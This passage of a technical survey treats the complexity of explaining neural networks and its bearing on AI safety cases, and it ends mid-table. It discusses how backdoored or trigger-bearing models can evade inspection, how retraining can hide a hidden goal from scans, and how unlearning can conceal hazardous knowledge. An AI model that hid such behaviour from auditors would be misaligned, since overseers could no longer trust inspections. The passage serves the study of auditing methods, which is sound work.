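If the model is a neural network, restricting the inputs doesn't change the complexity class, because a somewhat larger network can combine the model and the detector. A single perceptron can't always combine the two. Even if the detector is also a perceptron, finding the fewest input changes that flip a perceptron's output becomes NP-complete, because the two thresholds together can force a sum to equal an exact total.

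Excluding absurd inputs doesn't make the general problem easier for networks, which weakens the reply to the hardness theorems that the difficulty comes only from such inputs. The reply could still be right about particular models and detectors, since this is another worst-case result. Amir and colleagues also point out that a real detector only approximates the set of realistic inputs, and that some approximations might make explanations easier to compute.

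For a safety case, the restriction changes the claim to "the model never deceives on inputs that the detector accepts". That may be enough if the deployed system runs the detector and blocks the inputs it rejects. If it doesn't, the developer has to show that the excluded inputs won't occur, which is difficult when people looking for jailbreaks can type strange strings of characters that may be unrealistic in ordinary conversation.

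### Passing every local test

An auditor could correctly explain each of the eight possible decisions of the lender's network with a single inner neuron, {a} or {b}, even though neither circuit is globally faithful. But an auditor who treats one of these local explanations as global can miss a failure. The circuit {a} fails on only one of the eight inputs, (0,1,1), so it passes any set of tests that omits this input. A circuit for a language model could similarly leave out the neurons that respond to a trigger phrase and still match the model on every prompt without the phrase.

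Adolfi and colleagues think the gap in complexity between the local problem, which is NP-complete, and the global one, which is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, partly explains such interpretability illusions. Adding test inputs doesn't close the gap, because finding a small circuit that is faithful on a finite list is still in NP. Tests drawn from the same distribution as deployment inputs can support a claim about deployment, but how strongly they support it depends on how many there are.

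A local result can still disprove a global explanation. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every input. For the applicant (0,1,1), changing income alone turns approval into refusal, so income by itself is a contrastive reason. An auditor who finds this case knows that any global explanation of the lender's model that leaves out income is wrong, even if it has passed every other test.

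## Whether worst-case results describe networks that were actually trained

The local and global hardness theorems cover every possible network. To prove one, a researcher only has to show that *some* networks encode a hard puzzle. In the party network, for example, a person chose the connections to represent who knows whom. Developers instead start with random weights and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the model's errors on the training data. Perhaps training on text or photographs never produces a network that encodes a hard puzzle.

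The theorems don't settle whether worst-case results describe trained networks. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for finding minimum circuits fails on some networks, but those networks can differ from one method to the next, and they might be common or extremely rare.

### What an average-case theorem would need

An *average-case* result describes how well methods do on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. For Clique, the distribution could be as simple as a coin flip for each pair of guests. For trained networks, it would have to specify the architecture, the training data, the training procedure and the random starting weights, and how each changes as networks grow. The theorem would also have to specify the question, the inputs the explanation covers and the share of networks on which a method may fail. The result, for example, might be that no polynomial-time method finds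 a minimum circuit for more than 1 percent of the networks that a given recipe produces. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural text, so stating such a theorem for a language model would require a simplified substitute for that distribution.

There seems to be no theorem of this kind about circuits or sufficient reasons. The closest relative is a conjecture about *untrained* networks. ARC had conjectured, for random logical circuits, that a property too surprising to be a coincidence always has a short explanation. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) adapts this to networks with random weights. The new version supposes that there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a network C and a piece of advice π, whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C, such that

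- if C has the surprising property, some π makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random networks, no π makes V accept.

The second condition stops V from accepting everything. Acceptance still doesn't prove that a network has the property, because V may accept up to 1 percent of random networks whether or not they have it.

The conjecture needs a baseline for what counts as a coincidence, so the paper works out when very wide random networks behave like random functions. They do exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4 on such inputs, so it would have to be shifted down. The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true.

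Even if it is true, it implies only that the advice exists, and an auditor would still have to find it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes the same distinction for formal proofs about large networks, where a compact proof may not exist, and there may be no way to find it if it does. Training also makes networks very unlike random ones, so theory has not settled the case that matters for safety, and the available evidence comes from experiments.

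### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find. One candidate is redundancy. If one in a thousand candidate circuits were small and faithful, a random search would need only about a thousand tries. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the faithful circuits exactly is #P-complete even for a single input, so there is probably no efficient general way to learn exactly how common they are. Even so, a modest random sample would reveal faithful circuits if they were abundant.

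They think the empirical evidence to date "speaks against" helpful structure, though the search methods could also explain the poor circuits they cite. Their paper appeared in 2025, before a series of studies found individual neurons much easier to understand than most researchers had believed.

The best known is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026. It begins with InceptionV1, an early image classifier that helped convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata kept the size and training data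 the same but retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of them were.

Cammarata's essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. These figures depend on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

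In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token, or piece of text, to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped these connections into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

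Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

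Some researchers read the evidence differently. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts, although different concepts tend to activate them at different strengths. This is partly compatible with the Goodfire results, which are clearest for strong activations. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

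*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, keeping only the strongest activations and allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number it had to keep for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. A smaller set might work as well, since the strongest neurons aren't necessarily the best ones to keep, but finding the smallest such set is the kind of search that the theorems show is hard in general.

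### Why readable neurons do not make circuits easy to find

Every neuron in the party network has a single, readable meaning, such as "Ann is present" or "Ann and Ben are both present". Finding a small faithful circuit in such networks is still NP-hard. Neurons are also readable in the construction that places the global circuit problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where each pair of neurons stands for one term of a logical formula. The hardness comes from how the neurons combine, so finding that real neurons have clear meanings wouldn't remove it.

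How hard it is to find the neurons behind a behavior depends on how their effects combine. Suppose an auditor wants to know which five of 1,000 neurons to switch off to make a model forget a fact. If the effects simply add up, the auditor can switch off each neuron separately and take the five with the largest effects, which requires about 1,000 runs. If some neurons take over when others are switched off, testing them one at a time can be misleading, and there are about 8 trillion sets of five to consider.

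Transformers have both additive and nonlinear effects. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Its direct effect on that total is therefore additive, and Shone and Dunlap found that the vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But later neurons respond to the total nonlinearly. Shone and Dunlap also report that a model usually still gets a fact right until a researcher has altered many of its neurons. These neurons mostly represent ideas related to the fact, which helps an auditor decide where to look, but single-neuron tests may still miss the combination that matters.

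An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), using features from a learned dictionary instead of neurons, shows how readable parts can be misinterpreted. When a model was asked the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was involved in writing colours as computer codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

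The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by likelihood. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With examples of text that activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Information about which later features each one feeds into lowered the score to 0.381, and all the available information lowered it to 0.355. The groups were chosen to be confusing, so typical features may be easier to tell apart.

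Practical circuit searches can still benefit from readable neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and built a method that traces circuits directly from neuron to neuron. An auditor who uses it doesn't have to train a sparse autoencoder or account for its errors. This helps with finding defects and explaining particular behaviours, neither of which requires the smallest circuit.

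The neuron studies help less with absence claims, because they mostly measure averages over ordinary text. A 2.9 percent rise in average loss could be spread evenly, or it could include a few inputs on which the model behaves completely differently. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that fit a large sample of text may not fit those situations.

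### Using the structure of natural data

If trained networks are easier to explain than the worst case, the reason may be the hierarchical structure of their data. Photographs contain objects, which have parts, which have textures. A long text has a topic and tone that change slowly, and grammatical details that change with every word. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to exploit this hierarchy with *renormalisation*, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail.

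In a simple case, a physicist studying a magnet replaces each small block of atoms with one average value, adjusts the equations to fit the blocks, and repeats the process with larger blocks. With each step, some quantities matter more and others become negligible. Eventually, a few quantities are enough to predict how the whole magnet behaves.

For a neural network, the method would start with a set of features, a measure of how coarse or fine each one is, and a quantity X that matters for safety, such as the probability of a deceptive answer. It should return a shorter list of coarse features c and a limit on the influence of the fine details f that it leaves out. In its strongest form, which Greenspan and colleagues call *separation of scales*, the limit is

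|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε for all fine details f and f′.

Suppose that, given the coarse features, the probability of a deceptive answer is at most 1 percent for some choice of the fine details, and ε is 0.5 percentage points. Then the probability is at most 1.5 percent for any choice of the fine details. The developer could make a safety claim that covers the unexplained part of the network without finding a minimum circuit.

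The limit is hard to establish. For an arbitrary network, "no change to the fine details moves X by more than ε" is another claim about every case, so testing changes one at a time can't prove it. The programme would therefore have to derive the limit from the way training organises a network, as physicists can for some systems. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic limit is a more realistic goal than a strict one, but a probabilistic limit may still allow a rare trigger.

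So far this is a research agenda without a working method. The plan is to first build a toy model trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, to learn how networks represent different scales, and then to develop a general tool that extracts such a hierarchy from real models, as sparse autoencoders extract features. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right measure of scale for a network, that the tool may need too much computing power to run on the largest models, and that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. They also warn of what physicists call "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which fade as the description gets coarser but still have a decisive effect on the whole system. A neuron that responds only to a secret trigger phrase could be an example.

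### When the network is not a typical one

Even if almost all trained networks are easy to inspect, a method's average performance is the wrong guide for a safety case. A safety case concerns one particular model, and people or training procedures may have selected that model in a way that makes inspection fail.

Worst-case results apply most clearly when an attacker plants a hidden behaviour and knows which tools the auditor will use. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a network can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would detect.

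Selection can also happen without an attacker. In the earlier example, where 10 percent of models had a hidden goal and a scan caught 90 percent of those, a clean scan lowered the risk to about 1 percent. Suppose a developer scans 1,000 such models and retrains the 90 that fail until they pass. Suppose also that retraining removes the hidden goal in 60 of them but only hides it from the scan in the other 30. All 1,000 models now pass, but 40 of them, or 4 percent, still have a hidden goal, and running the same scan again won't find it. Amodei's proposal to scan a model, train it to fix the problems and scan it again carries this risk unless the retraining removes problems much more often than it hides them.

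There is evidence that training can hide things in this way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Nobody had asked for concealment, but the training rewarded poor performance on the hazardous material, and hiding the knowledge was one way to achieve that.

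The same study gives some reason for optimism, because examining neurons helped to show how the methods hid the knowledge. In other tests, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. But these models had not been trained to defeat the comparison, and the comparison requires an original that the auditor can trust.

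The selection argument is also incomplete, because the existence of networks that defeat inspection doesn't show that gradient descent would find one, even under pressure to pass a scan. How much weight the worst case deserves therefore depends partly on the model's history. A developer who trained the model from scratch and kept some inspection methods out of both training and model selection can argue that nothing favoured models that defeat those methods. That argument is much weaker for a model that was retrained until it passed inspection, and someone who downloaded the weights from a stranger can't make it at all.

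## What becomes feasible when some quantity is small

A developer can measure some of a model's properties, whatever the model's history, and can decide how large an explanation to look for. Parameterized complexity is the study of which of these quantities make a hard problem manageable when they are small.

Suppose an auditor wants an explanation with k = 10 features for a model with n = 1,000 features. A method that needs n^k steps would take 10^30 steps, or about 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A method that needs 2^k · n steps would take about a million steps, or about a millisecond. Doubling n while k stays at 10 multiplies the first method's time by 1,024 and the second's by 2.

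Trying every set of k features takes roughly n^k steps. The exact number of ten-feature sets is smaller than n^10, but testing them all would still take 8 million years. Problems that can be solved by a method of this kind form the class XP. They are feasible for k = 2 or 3 but infeasible for k = 10. Fixed-parameter tractability is better but doesn't guarantee speed. With k = 50, even 2^k · n steps take 36 years, and the factor F(k) can grow much faster than 2^k.

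Trying every set works for contrastive reasons on any model that is quick to run, including a neural network. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that when features are yes-or-no, flipping every feature in a minimum contrastive reason must change the output, since otherwise a smaller set would do. Each set therefore needs only one run. An auditor who wants to know whether deleting one or two words from a 1,000-word prompt changes a model's answer needs about 500,000 runs. If the auditor may also replace the words, and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the number rises to about 10^15.

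The same approach doesn't work for finding sufficient reasons. Checking even one set of features means considering every possible combination of values for the other features, so for a neural network there may be no fast method even when k = 0.

### Trees, rules and majority votes

Ordyniak and colleagues set out to map 2,304 combinations of model, explanation and parameter, all for models simpler than neural networks. They study decision trees, decision sets (unordered if-then rules with a default output), decision lists (in which the first rule that applies decides the output), and ensembles that take a majority vote among several such models. The original 2024 version of the paper also included decision diagrams that test the features in a fixed order.

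| Model | What is small | Minimum sufficient reason | Minimum contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Size of the reason | W[1]-hard | Polynomial time, whatever the size |
| Decision set or list | Size of the reason | coNP-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Decision set or list | Size of the reason and length of each rule | coNP-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Ensemble of trees | Number of trees | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
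| Ensemble of trees | Size of the reason and of each tree | coNP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | Number of trees and of their rarer leaves | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Ensemble of sets or lists | Number of models and of rules in each | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |

W[2] contains W[1], so a W[2]-hard problem is at least as hard as a W[1]-hard one. "Rarer leaves" means a tree's approving leaves or its refusing leaves, whichever are fewer.

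The entries marked coNP-hard are the most discouraging because the problem stays hard even when the reason has some small fixed size. For a decision set, even checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is hard. By this measure, decision sets are harder to explain than decision trees, though they look at least as readable.

### How two of the fast methods work

The row on short rules is the easiest to understand. Ordyniak and colleagues use this decision list as an illustration, written here with "approve" and "refuse" as the outputs:

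1. If x = 1 and y = 1, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if x = 0 and z = 0, approve.
3. Otherwise, if y = 0 and z = 1, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 3 refuses the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1. To find a small change that brings approval, we can pick an approving rule as a target and make whatever changes it requires. If an earlier refusing rule still applies, at least one of its conditions has to change, so we try each in turn. We repeat this until no earlier refusing rule applies or we have made k changes. With rule 4 as the target, rule 3 is the only earlier refusing rule that applies, and changing either y or z stops it from applying. Therefore {y} and {z} are each contrastive reasons.

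If no rule has more than t conditions, each step has at most t options. There are at most k steps, so the search follows at most t^k paths for each target. With t = 3 and k = 5, this is 243 paths, while a model with 1,000 features has about 8 trillion sets of five features. The advantage disappears when rules are long, because t is then large.

The row on ensembles with few rarer leaves relies on a different idea, that many features may be interchangeable. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 tests on each applicant and decides by a majority vote among three trees. Tree A refuses only applicants who fail all of tests 1 to 400, tree B only those who fail all of tests 301 to 700, and tree C only those who fail all of tests 601 to 1,000. Each tree has 400 approving leaves but only one refusing leaf.

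Tests 1 to 300 affect only tree A, and they all affect it in the same way. The 1,000 tests fall into five such groups:

- tests 1 to 300, for A alone;
- tests 301 to 400, for A and B;
- tests 401 to 600, for B alone;
- tests 601 to 700, for B and C;
- tests 701 to 1,000, for C alone.

For an applicant who passes everything, a search for the minimum sufficient reason only has to decide whether to hold none, one or all of the tests fixed in each of the five groups, which gives 3^5 = 243 candidates. Checking a candidate means considering whether the applicant passes all, some or none of the tests in each group, which gives at most 243 cases. The whole search therefore covers at most about 59,000 cases. It finds that a single test, such as test 350, is enough, because passing it secures the votes of both A and B.

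For an applicant who fails every test, the minimum reason for refusal is much longer, at 700 tests, either all those used by A and B or all those used by B and C. The search finds it just as quickly, because the running time depends on the number of refusing leaves and not on the size of the reason.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove a more general result. They translate the ensemble into a diagram of logic gates, with one AND gate for each rarer leaf and one gate for the majority vote. The diagram would be a tree without those AND gates, and a diagram so close to a tree has low *rank-width*, which means roughly that one can keep splitting it into parts that interact in only a few ways. They then write "S is a sufficient reason" as a logical formula about the diagram, and an existing algorithm finds the smallest S that satisfies it. The running time grows steeply only with the rank-width and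 the length of the formula, which is constant. Similar formulas cover contrastive reasons and global explanations.

The method may have to handle as many as 3^L groups of features when there are L rarer leaves, because each leaf can require a pass on a given test, require a fail or ignore the test. Three leaves allow 27 groups, but 20 allow about 3.5 billion. A random forest with a hundred trees and dozens of leaves in each is therefore far too large for this guarantee to be practical, even though the problem is formally tractable.

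### What helps with neural networks

The rank-width theorem covers the party network, because the network's hidden neurons are AND gates and its output neuron only counts the active ones. If the guests stood in a line and each knew only their neighbours, finding a small sufficient reason would be easy. But the theorem allows only a fixed number of counting gates, and in a real network almost every neuron adds up its inputs and would need at least one.

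Shallow networks need not be easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit is W[1]-hard even if depth counts as a parameter. The circuit version of the party network shows why. It has one input, one output, weights that all equal 1, and four layers however many guests there are. A circuit for ten guests who all know one another has 10 guest neurons, 45 pair neurons, the input and the output, 57 in total. A method whose running time grew explosively only with the depth and the circuit's size would therefore be a fixed-parameter method for Clique.

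Adolfi and colleagues prove this hardness for many quantities taken together, including the model's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the circuit's depth, width and size. Similar results hold for finding a few neurons to disable or clamp, and patching is W[2]-hard. Finding sufficient reasons is also W[1]-hard, even in networks with one hidden layer.

Robustness is an exception. Suppose an auditor has a set H of neurons and wants to know whether removing any k of them would change the model's output on a given input. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, since the auditor can try every subset. For the lender's network and H = {a, b}, this takes four runs. With twenty neurons it takes about a million runs, and with forty about a trillion.

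This could be useful for checking a safeguard that researchers have already located. If H consists of 20 neurons that seem responsible for a model's refusal of a dangerous request, about a million runs can establish whether the refusal depends on any particular combination of them. The result would hold only for that request, and it would not show whether some neuron outside H can override the refusal. The theorem also doesn't help researchers choose H.

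To extend the claim to every input, the method has to try every input, so there must also be few input neurons, each with only a few possible values. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that questions such as whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output are W[1]-hard in the number of input neurons. Having few input neurons therefore doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable when they can take any real value.

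### What could be small in a frontier model

A frontier model's depth is small compared with almost everything else about it, but small depth doesn't make explaining the model feasible. Neither does rounding weights to a few bits, which developers often do to save memory, because explaining a network can be hard even when its weights are as simple as possible. The connections between neurons are heavily tangled, since each neuron in a typical layer receives signals from thousands of others.

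The circuit for a narrow behaviour might be small, but the circuit for a model's general performance seems to be large. In inneratom-ai's test of the largest Gemma 3 model, the circuit had about 286,000 neurons for each token. Even small circuits are W[1]-hard to find, so knowing that one exists wouldn't be enough to make the search feasible.

The most promising quantities are those the auditor controls, such as the number of neurons in H, the number of changes to consider, or the number of pieces into which a prompt is divided. If a long prompt has 16 paragraphs and each counts as one feature, the auditor can run the model with every combination of paragraphs deleted, which takes 65,536 runs. From the results, the auditor can find the smallest set of paragraphs that fixes the answer no matter which of the others are deleted. But making a quantity small by choice usually narrows the claim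 as well. In this example the explanation covers only deletions, and someone who rewrites a paragraph could still change the answer.

Adolfi and colleagues recommend that theorists and experimenters work together on this, with experimenters suggesting which quantities to study and then testing whether they stay small in practice. One candidate is q, the number of neurons whose effects on some behaviour do not simply add up. An auditor could measure every combination of these q neurons, measure the others one at a time, and use the results to work out the best set to disable. With q = 20 and a million other neurons, this would take about 2 million runs. Self-repair is a reason to fear that q is large, but researchers could measure it.

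### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

W[1]-hardness rules out fixed-parameter methods, but it doesn't rule out methods much faster than trying every set. For example, a method for Clique that took n^√k steps would not contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, it would need about 3 billion steps, which would take a few seconds instead of 30 trillion years.

Researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to close gaps of this kind. *ETH and SETH lower bounds* (Pilipczuk, 2017) gives the example of Hamiltonian Cycle, which asks for a round trip that visits every point in a graph once. The obvious method takes n! steps, and better ones take 2^n and 1.657^n. Assuming P ≠ NP is not enough to determine whether any method could take only 2^√n. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no method for Clique takes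 F(k) · n^g(k) steps if g grows more slowly than k, so trying every set was essentially the best anyone could do.

Bounds of this kind lost their support in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The algorithm also counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later. Their proof needs no earlier results.

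NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness proofs are unaffected because they consist of translations between problems and don't use the hypothesis. The results above for trees, rules and neural networks therefore still hold, as do their consequences if P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. But auditors have lost the assurance that n^k is close to the best possible. Researchers are already looking for other ways to support such bounds. The paper by Brunner and colleagues cites a 2017 result by Pasin Manurangsi about finding the k points in a graph with the most links among them. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi posted a new version and changed "ETH-hardness" in the title to "Almost-ETH-hardness".

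The hypothesis is related to W[1] through a class called M[1], which lies between FPT and W[1]. A typical problem in M[1] is a *miniature* version of satisfiability, in which the input has length N but the formula has only about k · log₂ N variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^(k · log₂ N) = N^k steps, as does trying every set of k points for Clique. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 100 variables and 10^30 assignments.

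Molter recalls the textbook facts that a version of the hypothesis is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1] and that M[1] is contained in W[1], which is why the hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1]. The new algorithms have explicit running times and refute this version too, so FPT = M[1], though W[1] may still be larger. Researchers had also asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies the hypothesis. If they had proved that it does, the refutation would have made Clique fixed-parameter tractable, and W[1]-hardness results would no longer be evidence against fixed-parameter tractability.

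None of this gives an auditor a faster tool. OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. That threshold applies to the version in an appendix, which achieves the paper's best bound. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables. The improvement also grows slowly with the number of variables, n. Fortnow gives the exponent in the running time as proportional to n · log log n / √(log n). If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 97 percent of n. It doesn't fall to a tenth of n until n has more than 6,000 digits.

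Hardness theorems can be just as misleading about networks of a particular size. P ≠ NP does not exclude a method for finding minimum circuits that takes n^(log log log n) steps. This is not polynomial, but for a billion neurons the exponent is only about 2.3, so the search would take less computation than training a frontier model. Nobody has such a method, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues propose would rule it out. But a developer can't conclude from NP-hardness and P ≠ NP alone that a search on a billion neurons would be infeasible.

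## How large a network exact solvers can explain

The results of existing programs are the best guide to what is feasible at a given network size. Several research groups have built explainers that return a sufficient reason or a circuit, along with a proof that it is correct. So far these explainers work on small image classifiers and spend most of their running time on calls to a verifier.

### One verifier call per feature

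Most formal explainers find a minimal sufficient reason by deletion, the one-by-one pruning described earlier, with a verifier making each check:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary.
3. Ask a verifier whether the output can now change.
4. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
5. Go on to the next feature, until each has had one turn.

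For the lender's applicant with all three features, this takes three calls, and property stays free. The verifier then finds a refusal at (0,0,1) when income is also free, and another at (0,1,0) when the guarantor is free instead, so the explainer fixes income and the guarantor again.

Deletion makes one solver call per feature, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 calls. Finding a *minimum* reason can take exponentially many calls. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) says this makes the search infeasible even for toy examples, unless the network has a special structure. Explainers for ordinary networks therefore compute minimal reasons instead.

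A sufficient reason, as defined earlier, fixes the output whatever values the other features take. Most verifier-based explainers also weaken this claim by letting each free pixel change only by a small amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The explanation therefore covers images that look the same to a person, but not a different photograph that shares the fixed pixels.

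### How a verifier answers

ReLU neurons make a call to the verifier hard. Each neuron is either on, and passes its input along, or off, and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula and the question is easy to answer. But if 50 neurons could be either on or off, there are 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15. Verifiers differ in how they avoid trying every pattern.

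A SAT solver works with yes-or-no variables, so it suits networks whose weights and activations have only two possible values. The explainer writes a formula that is true if the fixed features keep their values and the output changes. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the fixed features are a sufficient reason for the output.

An SMT solver adds arithmetic to this search. It guesses which neurons are on, then checks whether any input could produce that pattern. If none could, it rules out that combination of guesses, as a SAT solver does.

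Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, turns the question into an optimisation problem. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable d, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on, and the neuron's output a has to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

These conditions force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. The solver then searches for the smallest possible lead of the model's current answer over any other answer. If that lead is positive, the output can't change.

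Bound propagation starts without a search and pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. In the lender's network, suppose income and guarantor are fixed at 1 and property can be anything from 0 to 1. Then a lies between 0 and 1, b is 1, and the final sum a + b − 1 lies between 0 and 1. Because the sum is never negative, one quick pass proves approval. Simple ranges can be too wide, though. If one neuron adds x1 to the output and another subtracts it, the two always cancel, but their separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Better methods bound the output by linear functions of the input, so that such terms cancel. If the bounds still don't settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately. This "branch and bound" method gives exact answers for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

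### The state of the art in verification

The best verifiers combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation on graphics processors and adds branch and bound, with MILP for smaller networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

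The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel vary. Its size therefore makes verification look more scalable than it is. The benchmark for vision transformers gives a better idea of the difficulty. Its models are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and a simpler kind of normalisation. They classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

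Small networks can also be too hard for the best tools. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them easy to certify, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. It ran out of time on 2,994 tasks overall, and on 14 percent of the tasks for one network.

Verifiers also have bugs, so the contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark tests verifiers on networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs.

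### From hours to seconds for small classifiers

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal definition behind these explainers to a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. Early explainers translated the model and the question into a single problem for a SAT, SMT or MILP solver. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a neural network verifier instead. One of its test cases was TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway using images of 27 by 54 pixels. VeriX took 8,815 seconds, almost two and a half hours, to explain one output of a small convolutional version of TaxiNet.

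Two years later, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, explained the same kind of network in 36 seconds. Their method first merges neurons that behave alike near the given input, which leaves a smaller, abstract network. Each output of the abstract network is a range that always contains the original network's output, so a reason that is sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original.

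The reverse doesn't hold, because merging makes the ranges wider. In a toy example, fixing one feature leaves the predicted class with a score between 17 and 59 and its rival with one between 4 and 28. The ranges overlap, so the rival might score higher. The explainer looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the output changes, the feature being tested must stay fixed. If it doesn't, the explainer splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, this narrows the ranges to 37–55 and 8–22, so the predicted class always scores higher. The process starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time. It ends with the same explanation as deletion on the full network.

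| Classifier | Pixels | Deletion on the full network | With abstraction |
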